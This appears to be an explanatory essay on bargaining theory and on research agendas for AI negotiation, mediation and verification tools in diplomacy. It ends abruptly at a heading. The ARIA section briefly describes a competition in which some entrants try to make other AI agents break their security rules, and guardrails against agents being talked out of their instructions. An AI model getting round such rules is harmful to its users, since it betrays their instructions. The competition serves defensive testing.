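# Research agendas for building AI tools that improve international bargaining

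## Why states miss agreements that both would prefer

International bargaining is how governments settle disputes over territory, trade, weapons or shared resources by agreement. They bargain at treaty conferences, in ceasefire talks and in private exchanges between foreign ministries, often with a third country carrying messages between the sides. Researchers in artificial intelligence and in diplomacy programmes now propose to build AI tools that would search old treaties and records, simulate how another government might respond, translate, supply facts that both sides accept, look for possible settlements, mediate, and help draft terms that both sides will keep.

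These proposals assume that governments miss agreements that all of them would have preferred, which is not obvious. When two states fight, each may have preferred war to any deal the other could offer, in which case no tool would have helped. Political scientists have studied this question mostly through war, because war is the most destructive way for talks to fail.

### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) starts from the puzzle that states go to war even though both sides lose something by fighting. Whatever division of land or power a war ends with, the two states could have agreed on it beforehand and kept what the fighting destroyed. The puzzle remains even if each side expected to gain more than it lost, since a deal might have given each side more still.

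A small example shows why a deal that both states prefer to war should exist. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, and the winner of a war takes all of it. A would win with probability 0.6. War would cause losses of 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, in the same units as the prize. On average, fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B, a total of 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is the value a deal would save by avoiding war.

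A prefers any share above 0.50 to war. B prefers any share above 0.25 to war, which leaves A less than 0.75. So both prefer a deal that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 to war. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs of war are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the acceptable shares for A run from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of that range is the combined cost of the war, so acceptable deals exist whenever war is costly.

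A party's *threat point* is what it gets if talks fail. In a conflict, this is its expected result from fighting, here 0.50 for A and 0.25 for B. Its *reservation point* is the worst deal it would accept. The *bargaining range* is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, and the *surplus* is the value a deal creates beyond what the parties would get without it, here 0.25. Business schools teach the same ideas under other names. *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2016) calls the range the zone of possible agreement and traces the popular term BATNA, a negotiator's "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", to the threat points of game theory.

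Fearon's result depends on three assumptions: there is one true probability that A would win, neither state likes gambling for its own sake, and the prize can be divided at any point. He also treats each state as a single actor, so the model leaves out leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while their soldiers suffer the harm, though he thinks such leaders are very important in practice.

The range does not determine which deal the two sides will reach. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) set out conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. These include that no other deal is better for both parties, that removing options the parties would not have picked changes nothing, and that two parties in identical positions gain equally. Only one deal satisfies all of Nash's conditions. Known as the *Nash bargaining solution*, it maximises the product of the parties' gains over their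 threat points. In the example, the product is (*x* − 0.50)(0.75 − *x*), where *x* is A's share, and it peaks at *x* = 0.625. Each side ends up 0.125 better off than it would by fighting.

A gets the larger share here only because its threat point is better. If A could fight at a cost of 0.02 instead of 0.10, its threat point would rise to 0.58 and the Nash solution to 0.665, without any fighting. Nash acknowledged that he was idealising the bargainers by assuming that both are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about what the other wants.

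### Private information

Fearon's main explanation for war starts from the fact that governments are not fully informed about each other. *Private information* means facts about strength, costs or aims that one side knows and has reason to misstate.

Private information about strength can prevent agreement. Suppose that A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while B, which knows things about its own army that A does not, puts A's chance at 0.3. B would now rather fight than concede more than 0.45, and A will not accept less than 0.50, so neither sees a deal that both would accept. This happens whenever the two estimates differ by more than the combined cost of the war.

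Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain of victory and refused real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army. But it could not simply tell the Russians this. They had no reason to believe unsupported claims about the quality of Japan's army, as Fearon points out, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

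Uncertainty about the other side's willingness to fight can also prevent agreement, even when both sides agree on the military odds. Suppose A makes one demand, which B can accept or answer with war. A does not know whether war would cost B 0.15 or only 0.05. A can demand 0.65, which B will accept in either case, or 0.75, which B will accept only if its cost is high. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B's cost is high, and war would give A 0.50, demanding 0.75 yields 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70 on average. Because this is more than 0.65, a rational A makes the bigger demand and accepts a one-in-five chance of a war that neither side wants.

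A learns nothing by asking B about its costs, because B would claim they were low whether or not that was true. Fearon proves a version of this for the game just described. If B loses nothing by making a statement, and A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same. A can learn from a signal only if sending it has serious enough drawbacks that a bluffer might not do so, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance, or making a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break. Some of these signals themselves raise the danger of war.

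### Commitment problems

Two states can fight even if they know everything about each other. One cause is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides currently want fails because one side would later gain by breaking it.

Suppose the prize in the example pays out its value every year, with each later year counting 90% as much as the one before, and war has the same cost as before, incurred once. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will be 0.9 from next year on. Both sides would prefer a permanent split with 0.6 for A to war. For B, that split would be worth 4 in total, against 3.85 for fighting now. But next year A will be strong enough to push its share up to about 0.915, and B will give way, since fighting by then would be no better. B can foresee that even if A handed over the entire prize this year, B's total would be only about 1.77, so it attacks now. On Fearon's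 account, B fears the peace it would have to live with later more than any future attack.

Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with the Winter War of 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it could not trust Stalin not to use the islands as leverage for further demands. Fearon claims only that Stalin's inability to bind himself "may have led or contributed" to the war, since private information was also an obstacle to agreement.

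Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that scholars had relied too much on private information and too little on commitment problems to explain war. He finds that a large, fast shift in who would win is the common mechanism in wars against a rising rival, wars in which striking first brings a large advantage, and wars over territory that itself confers power. He also observes that private information explains long wars poorly, because after several years of fighting each side has a fair idea of what the other can do and will endure.

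### Indivisible stakes

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. The immediate quarrel behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. If the only possible outcomes are "all to A" and "all to B", both may lie outside the bargaining range.

Fearon accepts that an indivisible issue could logically prevent a deal, but he mostly rejects this explanation. States can add money, link one dispute to another, or take turns. Alternating kings in Madrid would have broken so many conventions that no government could have won domestic support for the idea, but that obstacle comes from politics and custom and has little to do with the throne itself.

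Powell argues that even when a prize cannot be divided, some deals are better for both sides than war, because the parties could draw lots. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that two countries that both trust a war simulator could let a single draw from it decide who gets the territory. With the numbers used above, the draw is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, while fighting is worth 0.50 and 0.25. But the loser of the draw then has to hand over the prize and may prefer to fight, so Powell classifies indivisible stakes as a commitment problem.

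### Time, attention and skill

In these models, states compute without effort, reach the same estimate from the same evidence, and, unlike diplomats, never run out of time.

Fearon deliberately leaves limits on human reasoning out of his theory, but he does not consider them minor. Because war is complicated, military analysts in two capitals may draw different conclusions from the same facts. He suspects that this may cause more disagreement about relative strength than secrets do. A rival's refusal to back down should make a rational leader less confident of winning, yet he knew of no clear case in the diplomatic record of a leader reasoning that way. This is a conjecture based on one scholar's reading of the archives, but it matters for AI tools because confusion is easier to reduce than secrecy.

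Some negotiations have too many possible deals to examine. With twenty open issues and three possible outcomes for each, there are about 3.5 billion packages, and a delegation with a deadline will look at very few of them. Negotiators also make avoidable mistakes. Sebenius complains that they, and even some people who teach negotiation, treat the no-deal option as a last resort to think about when talks collapse, when they should estimate it for both sides before talks open. Others say that a weak party "has no BATNA" (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), although refusing a deal always has some outcome, however unpleasant. His examples come mostly from business, but a foreign ministry that has not worked out what would follow a breakdown does not know its own reservation point, and it can unknowingly turn down a deal that both sides would prefer to no agreement.

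### Creating value and claiming it

When two sides bargain over a single divisible prize, their only joint gain comes from avoiding war, and any larger share for A leaves less for B. Most negotiations cover many issues, which lets the parties also increase the total value they divide. *The Manager as Negotiator* (Lax and Sebenius, 1986) bases its account of negotiation on the distinction between *creating* value and *claiming* it.

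In an example from Nash's paper, Bill and Jack have no money but own various small objects, which they value differently. If Bill swaps his book for Jack's pen, Bill gains 8 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 3. If Bill instead gives up his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Moving from the small swap to the large one is a *joint gain*, a change that makes at least one side better off and none worse off. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of deals with no joint gains left. *Capturing surplus* means getting a larger share of a deal's value without increasing the total, as when A talks B up from 0.625 to 0.70 in the prize example.

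States also make deals by trading things they value differently. In their 1979 peace treaty, Israel agreed to return the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt in exchange for an end to the state of war.

Creating value in a negotiation conflicts with claiming a share of it. *Business negotiation strategies*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, repeats the standard warning that negotiators who reveal too little about their interests will struggle to find trades that help both sides, while those who reveal too much invite the other side to take advantage. So two competent, wary delegations can settle for a deal much worse for both than one they could have reached, and each may still believe it did its job.

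### What better information and drafting could reach

Limits of time and skill are the most promising target for AI tools. Software can compare more packages than a delegation can, find a forgotten precedent overnight, or require a ministry to write down what it expects to happen if talks fail. None of this requires a government to reveal secrets or trust an enemy. AI tools also look able to help resolve disagreements between staffs who read the same evidence differently, if both governments accept the analysis.

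Private information is much harder to overcome. Governments have an incentive to bluff, which undermines a tool that only relays what they choose to tell it, just as it undermines direct talks and human mediation. Better estimates made from outside evidence could still narrow the gap between two sides' beliefs, but this would not always bring peace closer. In Powell's example, British leaders in 1939 grew less willing to accommodate Hitler as they became surer of what he wanted.

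Better information alone does not help with a commitment problem. In the example of the rising state, both sides already know everything, and B attacks because of what it knows. Clearer wording would not change A's incentives next year either. A change in the situation can help. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to transfer away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, and that European powers used to allow one another compensating gains for roughly this purpose. A tool might suggest such an arrangement or help check that a state is keeping to it, but a government still has to give something up. Indivisible stakes present a similar difficulty. Software can list side payments, linked issues and ways of taking turns, but a parliament can still find all of them unacceptable.

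Even if a tool works, its effect may be hard to detect. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that the conditions in Fearon's theory are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance. If so, a tool that removed some of the uncertainty would slightly lower the odds of war in each of many crises, and a single peaceful outcome would be very weak evidence that it had helped.

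## Who proposes to build these tools, and why before a crisis

Most of the people who want AI tools for international bargaining are AI researchers, or people who worry about what rival companies and governments will do with more powerful AI systems. A smaller group works in diplomacy programmes and starts from the problem that delegations have far more to read than they have time for.

### Two agendas from 2020

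Clifton's January 2020 agenda mainly concerns conflict between *transformative AI* systems, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton asks how such systems could end up in the wasteful fights that Fearon described, and most of his remedies are bargaining procedures for machines. In one of them, two AI systems each commit to carrying out a threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize. If both use the same rule to choose the split, such as the Nash bargaining solution, both prefer to honour it and neither carries out its threat. Clifton admits that this breaks down if the systems use different rules or value the outcomes slightly differently. The agenda matters for diplomacy because, as he notes, people who rely on narrow but powerful AI tools could fail to cooperate in the same ways.

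In December 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al.) proposed a research field. Seven of its eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper defines cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare, and it groups the skills involved into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding and communication correspond roughly to Fearon's problem of private information, and commitment to his commitment problem. The paper's suggested tools for people include machine translation, advisers that help people jointly understand the consequences of their actions, systems that search for deals, cryptographic methods that let an owner release information for one narrow use, and formal languages for writing binding commitments.

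Dafoe and colleagues also criticize their fellow AI researchers for putting much of their effort into chess, go, poker and other games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They sorted papers by keyword, which they call a rough proxy, and found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. A program that trains only on chess never encounters an offer that both players should accept. Dafoe and colleagues mention disarmament, nuclear war and pandemics to show how much is at stake, but they do not expect the field to focus on such global problems immediately.

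The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* invites grant proposals for tools that improve negotiation and conflict resolution, help people with conflicting interests make decisions together, or design institutions that make cooperation easier. Its high-stakes domains include climate change and armed conflict. The tools must deal directly with *mixed motives*, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. Most projects that summarise text, analyse data or use a chatbot do not meet this requirement. Applicants have to state what they count as a good outcome, and the Foundation encourages them to compare the results with what people achieve unaided.

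### Forethought's list

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle rapid AI progress, has made the fullest case for building such tools soon. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) is for people who work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Forethought wants tools for forecasting and fact-checking, tools for coordination, including automated negotiation and treaty verification, and tools against specific dangers, such as screening systems that stop people from ordering dangerous viruses. An AI arms inspector might examine secrets that a country would never show a human inspector, if both sides trusted it not to leak them.

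Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a series of essays that describe possible products in enough detail to encourage people to build them. In one essay, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the organisation describes six coordination technologies, in rough order of how achievable it thinks they are today:

1. *Fast facilitation*: an AI system interviews the members of a group in private, maps where they agree, and revises a proposal until it has broad support.
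2. *Automated negotiation*: AI delegates bargain on behalf of each party through a neutral AI mediator.
3. *Arbitrarily easy arbitration*: an AI adjudicator settles disputes over an agreement quickly and cheaply, and the parties can appeal to a human.
4. *Background networking*: AI assistants look for people who would gain from meeting each other.
5. *Structured transparency for democratic oversight*: AI systems compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and report mismatches without releasing the records.
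6. *Confidential monitoring and verification*: an AI auditor examines one party's secret data, answers questions that both parties agreed on, and then deletes the data.

A general platform for AI delegates and what Forethought calls *charter tech* support the other ideas. Charter tech is software that predicts how an institution's rules will work in practice and where someone could abuse them.

Forethought estimates that fast facilitation is feasible now, that high-stakes negotiation needs a level of security that nobody can yet provide, and that the really useful forms of confidential monitoring are technically difficult. It guesses, with low confidence, that legal and financial audits could be early uses of confidential monitoring. It has companies, communities and citizens in mind as much as states. Of these technologies, it ties confidential monitoring most closely to international deals,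 because states often cannot check whether the other side is complying.

80,000 Hours, which advises people who want their careers to do good, recommends working on much the same tools in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. It acknowledges that this profile draws extensively on Forethought's 2025 paper, so its agreement with Forethought adds little independent support.

### A research agency and a diplomacy programme

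The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on a related problem. Its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme to build tools that let AI agents deal safely with other agents when they cannot assume good faith. One component takes each user's own security rules and works out a shared set that all the agents can follow. ARIA suggests that teams could build bargaining engines, simulated negotiations and benchmarks for this component. It also wants guardrails to stop another party's agent from talking a user's agent out of its instructions.

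ARIA will test these tools in a public competition called the Arena, with an initial prize pool of £8 million. Some entrants will try to complete tasks without breaking their security rules, while others will only try to make them break those rules. ARIA had planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* web page now gives early 2027. Research teams can still apply for grants of £100,000 to £3 million, and the next cutoff date is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

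Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs is designing tools for diplomats. Its *Computational Statecraft* page describes a project, formerly named Move37, that is developing technical tools, institutional guidelines and advice on process for negotiation and conflict management. The project plans to combine language models with numerical simulators. At a February 2026 session on the project, summarised in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), panellists described talks with dozens of parties and thousands of documents. Gabriela Ramos gave the example of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which required processing 55,000 public comments and mapping the positions of 193 countries. The Center also offers working diplomats a primer, *AI for Diplomats*, on where AI is and isn't useful.

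A 2026 Belfer Center faculty award supports work by Ariel Procaccia, a Harvard computer scientist, on "generative negotiation". The AI system would suggest new issues and links between policies to give the parties more possible deals to choose from. Procaccia plans to test the idea in controlled geopolitical simulations.

| Who | Main users | What they ask for | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
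| Clifton | Designers and overseers of very powerful AI systems | Bargaining and commitment procedures | Powerful actors avoid destructive conflict |
| Dafoe and colleagues | People, organisations and machines | Tools, AI agents and research insights | Parties improve their joint welfare |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Groups of people with conflicting interests | Tools for negotiation, collective decisions and institutional design | Better resolution of a high-stakes problem, ideally compared with a human baseline |
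| Forethought | Citizens, companies and states | Six coordination technologies, AI delegates and charter tech | Helpful capabilities arrive before the dangers they address |
| 80,000 Hours | Institutions facing decisions about AI | Tools for forecasting, fact-checking and coordination | Better decisions in time to matter |
| ARIA | People and firms whose AI agents deal with other agents | Secure agents and reusable components | Real demonstrations, evidence of trustworthiness, and industry adoption |
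| Belfer Center | Diplomats and negotiators | Tools, guidelines and process advice | Responsible use in high-stakes talks |

### The case for building early

Forethought argues for building these tools soon because some AI capabilities create risks and others reduce them, so the order in which they arrive matters. When AI is improving quickly, a dangerous capability can appear within a few months, so developing a helpful tool a few months sooner could mean having it before the danger arrives. 80,000 Hours gives the example of verification tools, which might let parties agree on safety commitments before anyone has built the AI systems they cover. This is a case of differential development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that create it.

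If a dangerous capability will arrive in month 12, and a tool that would help governments deal with it is due in month 14, speeding up the tool by three months means it arrives first. If the tool is due in month 20, it will still be five months late. Usually nobody knows the gap in advance. If the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the danger to a year after it, a three-month speed-up has a one in eight chance of moving the tool from after the danger to before it. That chance is valuable if the danger is a catastrophe and the tool would help avert it, but much less so if governments would need years of trials before relying on the tool, because the date they start using it would then matter much more than the date it arrives.

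The hotline between Washington and Moscow shows the danger of building a communication tool too late. Dafoe and colleagues recall that the two governments installed it only after the 1962 crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba, when officials sometimes needed over half a day to handle a single message from the other side. The governments could presumably have installed it earlier, but the near-catastrophe may be what persuaded them. If so, a tool built before a crisis could still sit unused until one comes.

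Forethought's reason for developing these tools before a crisis would be that trust takes time. Writing about AI arbitration, it argues that people need a lot of confidence in a system's impartiality before they bind themselves to its decisions for meaningful stakes, so developers should start early and work in the open. The same reasoning seems stronger for an AI mediator between two hostile governments, because neither will want to find out during a crisis whether the software favours the other.

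The 2020 agendas give another reason to start early, which does not depend on predicting when a particular danger will arrive. Much cooperation depends on vocabularies, precedents and protocols that already exist, and Dafoe and colleagues worry that people will lock in poor ones as AI systems spread. Clifton suggests that early engineering choices, such as how much of an AI system's workings other parties can inspect, may determine which peaceful ways of bargaining are available later.

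Forethought adds that anyone can build a helpful tool without asking permission, whereas delaying a harmful one more often takes a consensus. That is true of a tool that a ministry uses alone, such as one that searches old treaties. Anyone can also write the software for a mediator or a verification system, but it works only if rivals agree to use it. Delay is difficult because it needs the same kind of agreement.

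80,000 Hours also considers whether this work could bring dangerous AI sooner, for instance because better forecasting tools might make AI systems better at planning. It replies that any extra hype or investment would be tiny compared with the billions of dollars already going into AI, and that builders can choose applications such as fact-checking, which seem safer than tools for strategic planning or persuasion. The first reply is convincing for a small charity project, but the second is harder to apply to diplomacy, because a tool that models how a rival government will respond is a strategic planning tool.

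### Four ways to speed a tool up

Forethought lists four ways to make a particular application available sooner: improving data and evaluation, building scaffolding, allocating computing power to it, and addressing barriers unrelated to AI.

Data and evaluation come first because developers need good examples of a task and a reliable way to score attempts at it. Forethought suggests creating benchmarks, or standard tests, for negotiation tools, and 80,000 Hours suggests collecting data on past negotiation mistakes. A good score also lets an AI system practise without human help, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did by playing go against itself. But the rules of go determine who won, and nothing comparable exists for a treaty. Dafoe and colleagues explain that researchers made early progress on two-player games of pure conflict partly because these have solutions that a computer can find efficiently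 and that guarantee a player a certain result whatever the opponent does. Bargaining lacks such solutions, so whoever writes the benchmark must decide which outcomes are better. A benchmark that scored only one side's share would reward a tool for increasing that share, even if another deal would have left both sides better off.

*Scaffolding* is the software that developers put around an existing model to make it better at a task, such as step-by-step procedures, access to documents, and checks on its answers. In negotiation, it might require a model to list each side's interests before proposing a package. The next generation of models may make scaffolding obsolete, but Forethought thinks it can still be worthwhile if the improvement comes at a critical time, or if people use the improved tool to produce data for later tools.

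As AI systems take over research, whoever allocates computing power increasingly decides which applications improve fastest. Forethought wants supporters of helpful tools to win over the leaders of AI companies and governments before this happens. It also warns that the tools could be expensive to run, because negotiation, arbitration and facilitation might all need a lot of computing power each time someone uses them. Wealthy actors could therefore benefit first by default, and the foreign ministry of a small, poor state would presumably get access much later.

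The last lever covers everything that keeps people from using a tool that already works, including clumsy interfaces, weak privacy protection, the lack of a trusted name, and unprepared institutions. This looks like the most important lever for diplomacy, because a better model is of little use to an embassy whose security rules forbid staff from showing it confidential cables.

### Whether the market will build them anyway

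Companies negotiate contracts every day and would pay for software that got them better terms. If AI firms will build negotiation tools for these customers anyway, charities and governments may waste money by also funding their development.

Forethought concedes much of this. It has trouble imagining how an important application could be brought forward by decades, and it expects a gain of only a few weeks or months for applications that are obviously profitable or fashionable. But it thinks that with help, applications that have weaker commercial incentives or are harder to envision might arrive many months or even years sooner. 80,000 Hours likewise advises people to look for gaps in the market. It points out that financial traders will pay for forecasting tools, but there is much less commercial pressure to predict other things.

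80,000 Hours also cites Covid-19 vaccines as evidence that markets leave useful products unbuilt, since researchers had proved the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s but the vaccines did not arrive until late 2020. The example is weaker than it sounds, because nobody could have made the vaccines before the virus existed. It does support a narrower claim, that work on a general technology before an emergency can shorten the response.

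Forethought suggests international diplomacy as a niche that deserves extra help, because it expects that coordination tools will "probably" spread more slowly there than in business, and that governments will respond less to commercial incentives. But slow adoption would also weaken the case for faster engineering. If a foreign ministry will take five years to approve a tool that companies already use, having the software six months earlier helps only if the approval process also starts six months earlier. Money might do more good paying for trials inside ministries, secure ways to handle documents, and published tests that sceptical officials could check.

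General progress in AI is another reason to prioritize, before a crisis, the work that better models won't do by themselves. Forethought acknowledges that some current work will soon be obsolete, and that waiting until the job can be done more easily is sometimes a realistic option. A more capable model may well write better treaty summaries without any special effort. But it will not give two governments experience of using the same system, or persuade them to agree in advance on how a mediator should handle their secrets.

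ARIA, a public funder, is supporting tools for a market it expects to grow. Its *Scaling Trust* programme thesis lists, among the aims of any ARIA programme, a capability that is unlikely to be achieved without the agency's intervention. ARIA also wants market demand to keep improving the tools after its funding ends. It thinks a public programme can start commercial adoption, and it plans a separate funding round for adoption in mid-2027. If that works for companies, diplomats may be able to use components that have already been tested, though ARIA's programme will not show whether a foreign ministry would trust them.

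### Where the agendas disagree

The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Belfer Center's panellists would fund work on different problems. Handling Ramos's 55,000 comments is a task for software that reads, sorts and summarises, and the Foundation excludes most projects of that kind. This makes sense for a funder with limited money, because plenty of others will build software that summarises documents. But a tool that only saves a delegation time may still make a deal possible, even if it does nothing about mixed motives.

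The Foundation and Forethought also differ on commercial projects. The Foundation says it is very unlikely to fund projects with significant commercial value, since it prefers work that would not happen without its funding. Forethought sees low-stakes use as preparation for harder cases. Its suggested first projects include buying an arbitration firm and letting AI delegates negotiate the office temperature.

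The gap is narrower than these rules suggest. The Foundation will consider work on excluded topics, such as the efficiency of companies, if researchers use them to draw conclusions that should carry over to important domains. In October 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published an account of a retreat it held on the subject. Participants recommended moving from low-stakes to high-stakes uses as the tools mature, and wanted more demonstrations of bargaining tools that are directly useful to people. So both organisations expect the tools to start with low-stakes uses, and they disagree mainly about who should pay for that stage.

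It is less clear how much trying these tools on an office thermostat can teach anyone about using them to negotiate a ceasefire. Forethought observes that low-stakes uses need less security, which makes them easier to try but less informative about security. They can show whether people find an AI delegate convenient and whether it understands what they want, but not whether it would withstand a foreign intelligence service. ARIA's Arena should come closer to testing that, because some entrants do nothing but attack the others.

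There is also disagreement about how many people should do this work. Forethought thinks that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on AI applications of this kind, including those for AI safety and biosecurity, and that the share could later pass half. 80,000 Hours would like a few hundred more people in its narrower area for now, citing the field's immaturity, uncertainty about which work is useful, and the possibility of harm.

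Most of these proposals aim to benefit all parties, though Forethought and 80,000 Hours both warn of misuse. A government may buy the tools for other reasons, such as national advantage. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), from the same institution as Computational Statecraft, urges the State Department to lead "To Keep America's Global Edge". Much of the software could serve either purpose. A simulator that helps a delegation find a trade the other side would welcome can also help it estimate the least the other side would accept.

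## Tools that search texts, precedents and positions

Before talks open, a delegation needs to know what the other governments have said, signed and voted for. Most of that record is public, but it is scattered across so many documents that a small team will miss things. Nandita Balakrishnan, a former intelligence analyst, gave an example at the Belfer Center's February session, which Digital Watch summarised. A mentor praised her first assessment, then pointed to a piece of data from ten years earlier that she had no way of knowing about and that undid her whole argument.

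### From documents to a brief

In 2019 Russia proposed that the United Nations start work on a new convention against cybercrime. The United States, the EU and their allies feared that it would undermine the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's existing cybercrime treaty, and its human-rights protections. Stanzel and Voelsen (2022) re-examined the dispute in *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for SWP, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, to ask what the opponents could have learned from software.

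A preparation tool first collects successive drafts, speeches, voting records and earlier treaties, each with its date, author and forum. In this dispute, the collection would have included a July 2019 UN report in which 61 states commented on cybercrime.

The next step is retrieval. The software cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. When a diplomat types a question, the software converts it in the same way and returns the passages with the closest numbers. A search for "sharing evidence across borders" can therefore find a speech about "mutual legal assistance". Ordinary keyword search is still needed as well, because the parties to a treaty may be disagreeing only about whether it should say "shall" or "should".

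A language model then reads the passages and fills in a table with a row for each state and a column for each issue. A useful cell holds a short description of the state's position and a supporting quotation with its date and source. Some cells require interpretation. The phrase "Council of Europe" appears 115 times in the 2019 report, and a government that mentioned it favourably probably had reservations about Russia's plan, even if it never said so. If a state has said nothing on an issue, the cell should stay empty.

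When a new draft or speech arrives, the software compares it with the old entry and flags any change. SWP's researchers think software could also spot delegations proposing similar amendments, and that this should be easier than with everyday writing because diplomatic language is formulaic. Finally, the language model drafts a brief from the table and links each claim to its source passage.

These tools aren't worth using on a small set of documents. The SWP researchers concede that it might have been easier to read all 61 statements on cybercrime.

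### The load at UNESCO

UNESCO had much more material to process for its recommendation on the ethics of AI. It consulted the public on a first draft from June to August 2020, through an online questionnaire, regional meetings and citizens' workshops, and received more than 50,000 comments. Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO puts the number at 55,000, which would take one person over 900 hours, or about 23 weeks of work, to read at one minute each. Her team used AI to integrate the comments.

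Public comments do not show what the member states wanted, so a tool that entered them in the table as government positions would mislead its users. Ramos mapped the states' positions separately, relying on briefings from teams of staff and on watching delegations line up over Zoom. If the text had thirty disputed points, a full table for 193 states would have had 5,790 cells. She told the February session that a repository of countries' traditional positions would have been a great help.

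Such a table can reveal odd alliances. Ramos found Russia and the United Kingdom on the same side, because some governments that usually support international instruments did not want UNESCO to have a role in this field. She called the British and asked whether they were happy to be on Russia's side, which made them pause. Software could have found the overlap, but using it took someone who knew that the British would be embarrassed. The member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021, according to CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

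### Research, analysis, strategy, execution

At the same session, Charlie Posniak, a research fellow at the Belfer Center, described how the team there divides a negotiator's work into four phases. *Research* means gathering evidence, and the team imagines AI agents that search on their own, check sources and write short biographies of the people across the table. *Analysis* means working out what each party wants and where the gaps are. *Strategy* means connecting a delegation's preferences to outcomes it could reach, with simulated opponents to practise against. *Execution* is the negotiation itself, during which the tools would mainly transcribe and translate.

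The four phases form a loop. A remark made during talks can change the analysis that night, so every phase needs to draw on the same store of documents and positions. Search tools are used mostly in the first two phases, but an error there carries into later work, because a wrong cell in the table becomes a wrong assumption in the strategy.

Posniak's team wants separate modules whose workings staff can inspect at each stage, instead of a chatbot that does everything. He argued that nobody can see why a language model recommends what it does, and that a government has to be able to explain why it shaped a treaty in a certain way.

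### SWP's two case studies

In their January 2022 study, Stanzel and Voelsen found no reliable sign that anyone was using AI systematically to prepare diplomatic negotiations, so they tried it themselves on two past cases.

One case was the customs union that Germany and Austria planned in 1930 and 1931 and abandoned under French pressure. The researchers asked Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, to give its language model a short summary of one German instruction from March 1931. The model produced five possible continuations. One absurdly had Germany shutting Austria out of the union. Another suggested bringing in Czechoslovakia, which the researchers found interesting because the idea had played little part in German planning.

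However, a senior German official, Gerhard Köpke, had already proposed in February 1931 that Germany admit both France and Czechoslovakia as equal partners, and the researchers could not establish why nobody pursued the idea. The model may also have learned from histories of the period, so the test provides little evidence about its foresight. If anything, the case supports searching a ministry's own files.

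In the other case, the cybercrime vote, the researchers worked with help from the German Foreign Office. They trained a model on UN General Assembly votes from 1995 onwards and on facts about each state, such as its type of government and its memberships. They used it to predict which states were most likely to change their vote on a recurring resolution. The model listed 37 for the 2019 vote, and the researchers removed the United States, Canada and South Korea as implausible, leaving 34.

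Of those 34 states, 21 changed and 13 did not. Another 19 states changed without appearing on the list. The list was therefore right about 62% of the time and caught just over half of the changes. Picking 34 of the 193 members at random would have caught about seven, so the model did much better than chance. The 2018 resolution passed by 94 votes to 59, and it would still have passed by 84 to 69 if all ten supporters on the list had switched to voting no. This does not support the SWP researchers' claim that winning over those ten would have put defeat of the resolution within reach.

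Simply recording governments' past positions did better where they had already committed themselves. By the end of 2018, 29 states had written or sponsored Russia's earlier resolution and 31 had declared against it. A year later, 57 of those 60 voted as expected. The other 133 states were harder to predict, and a delegation would want to know about those.

### What negotiators would not hand over

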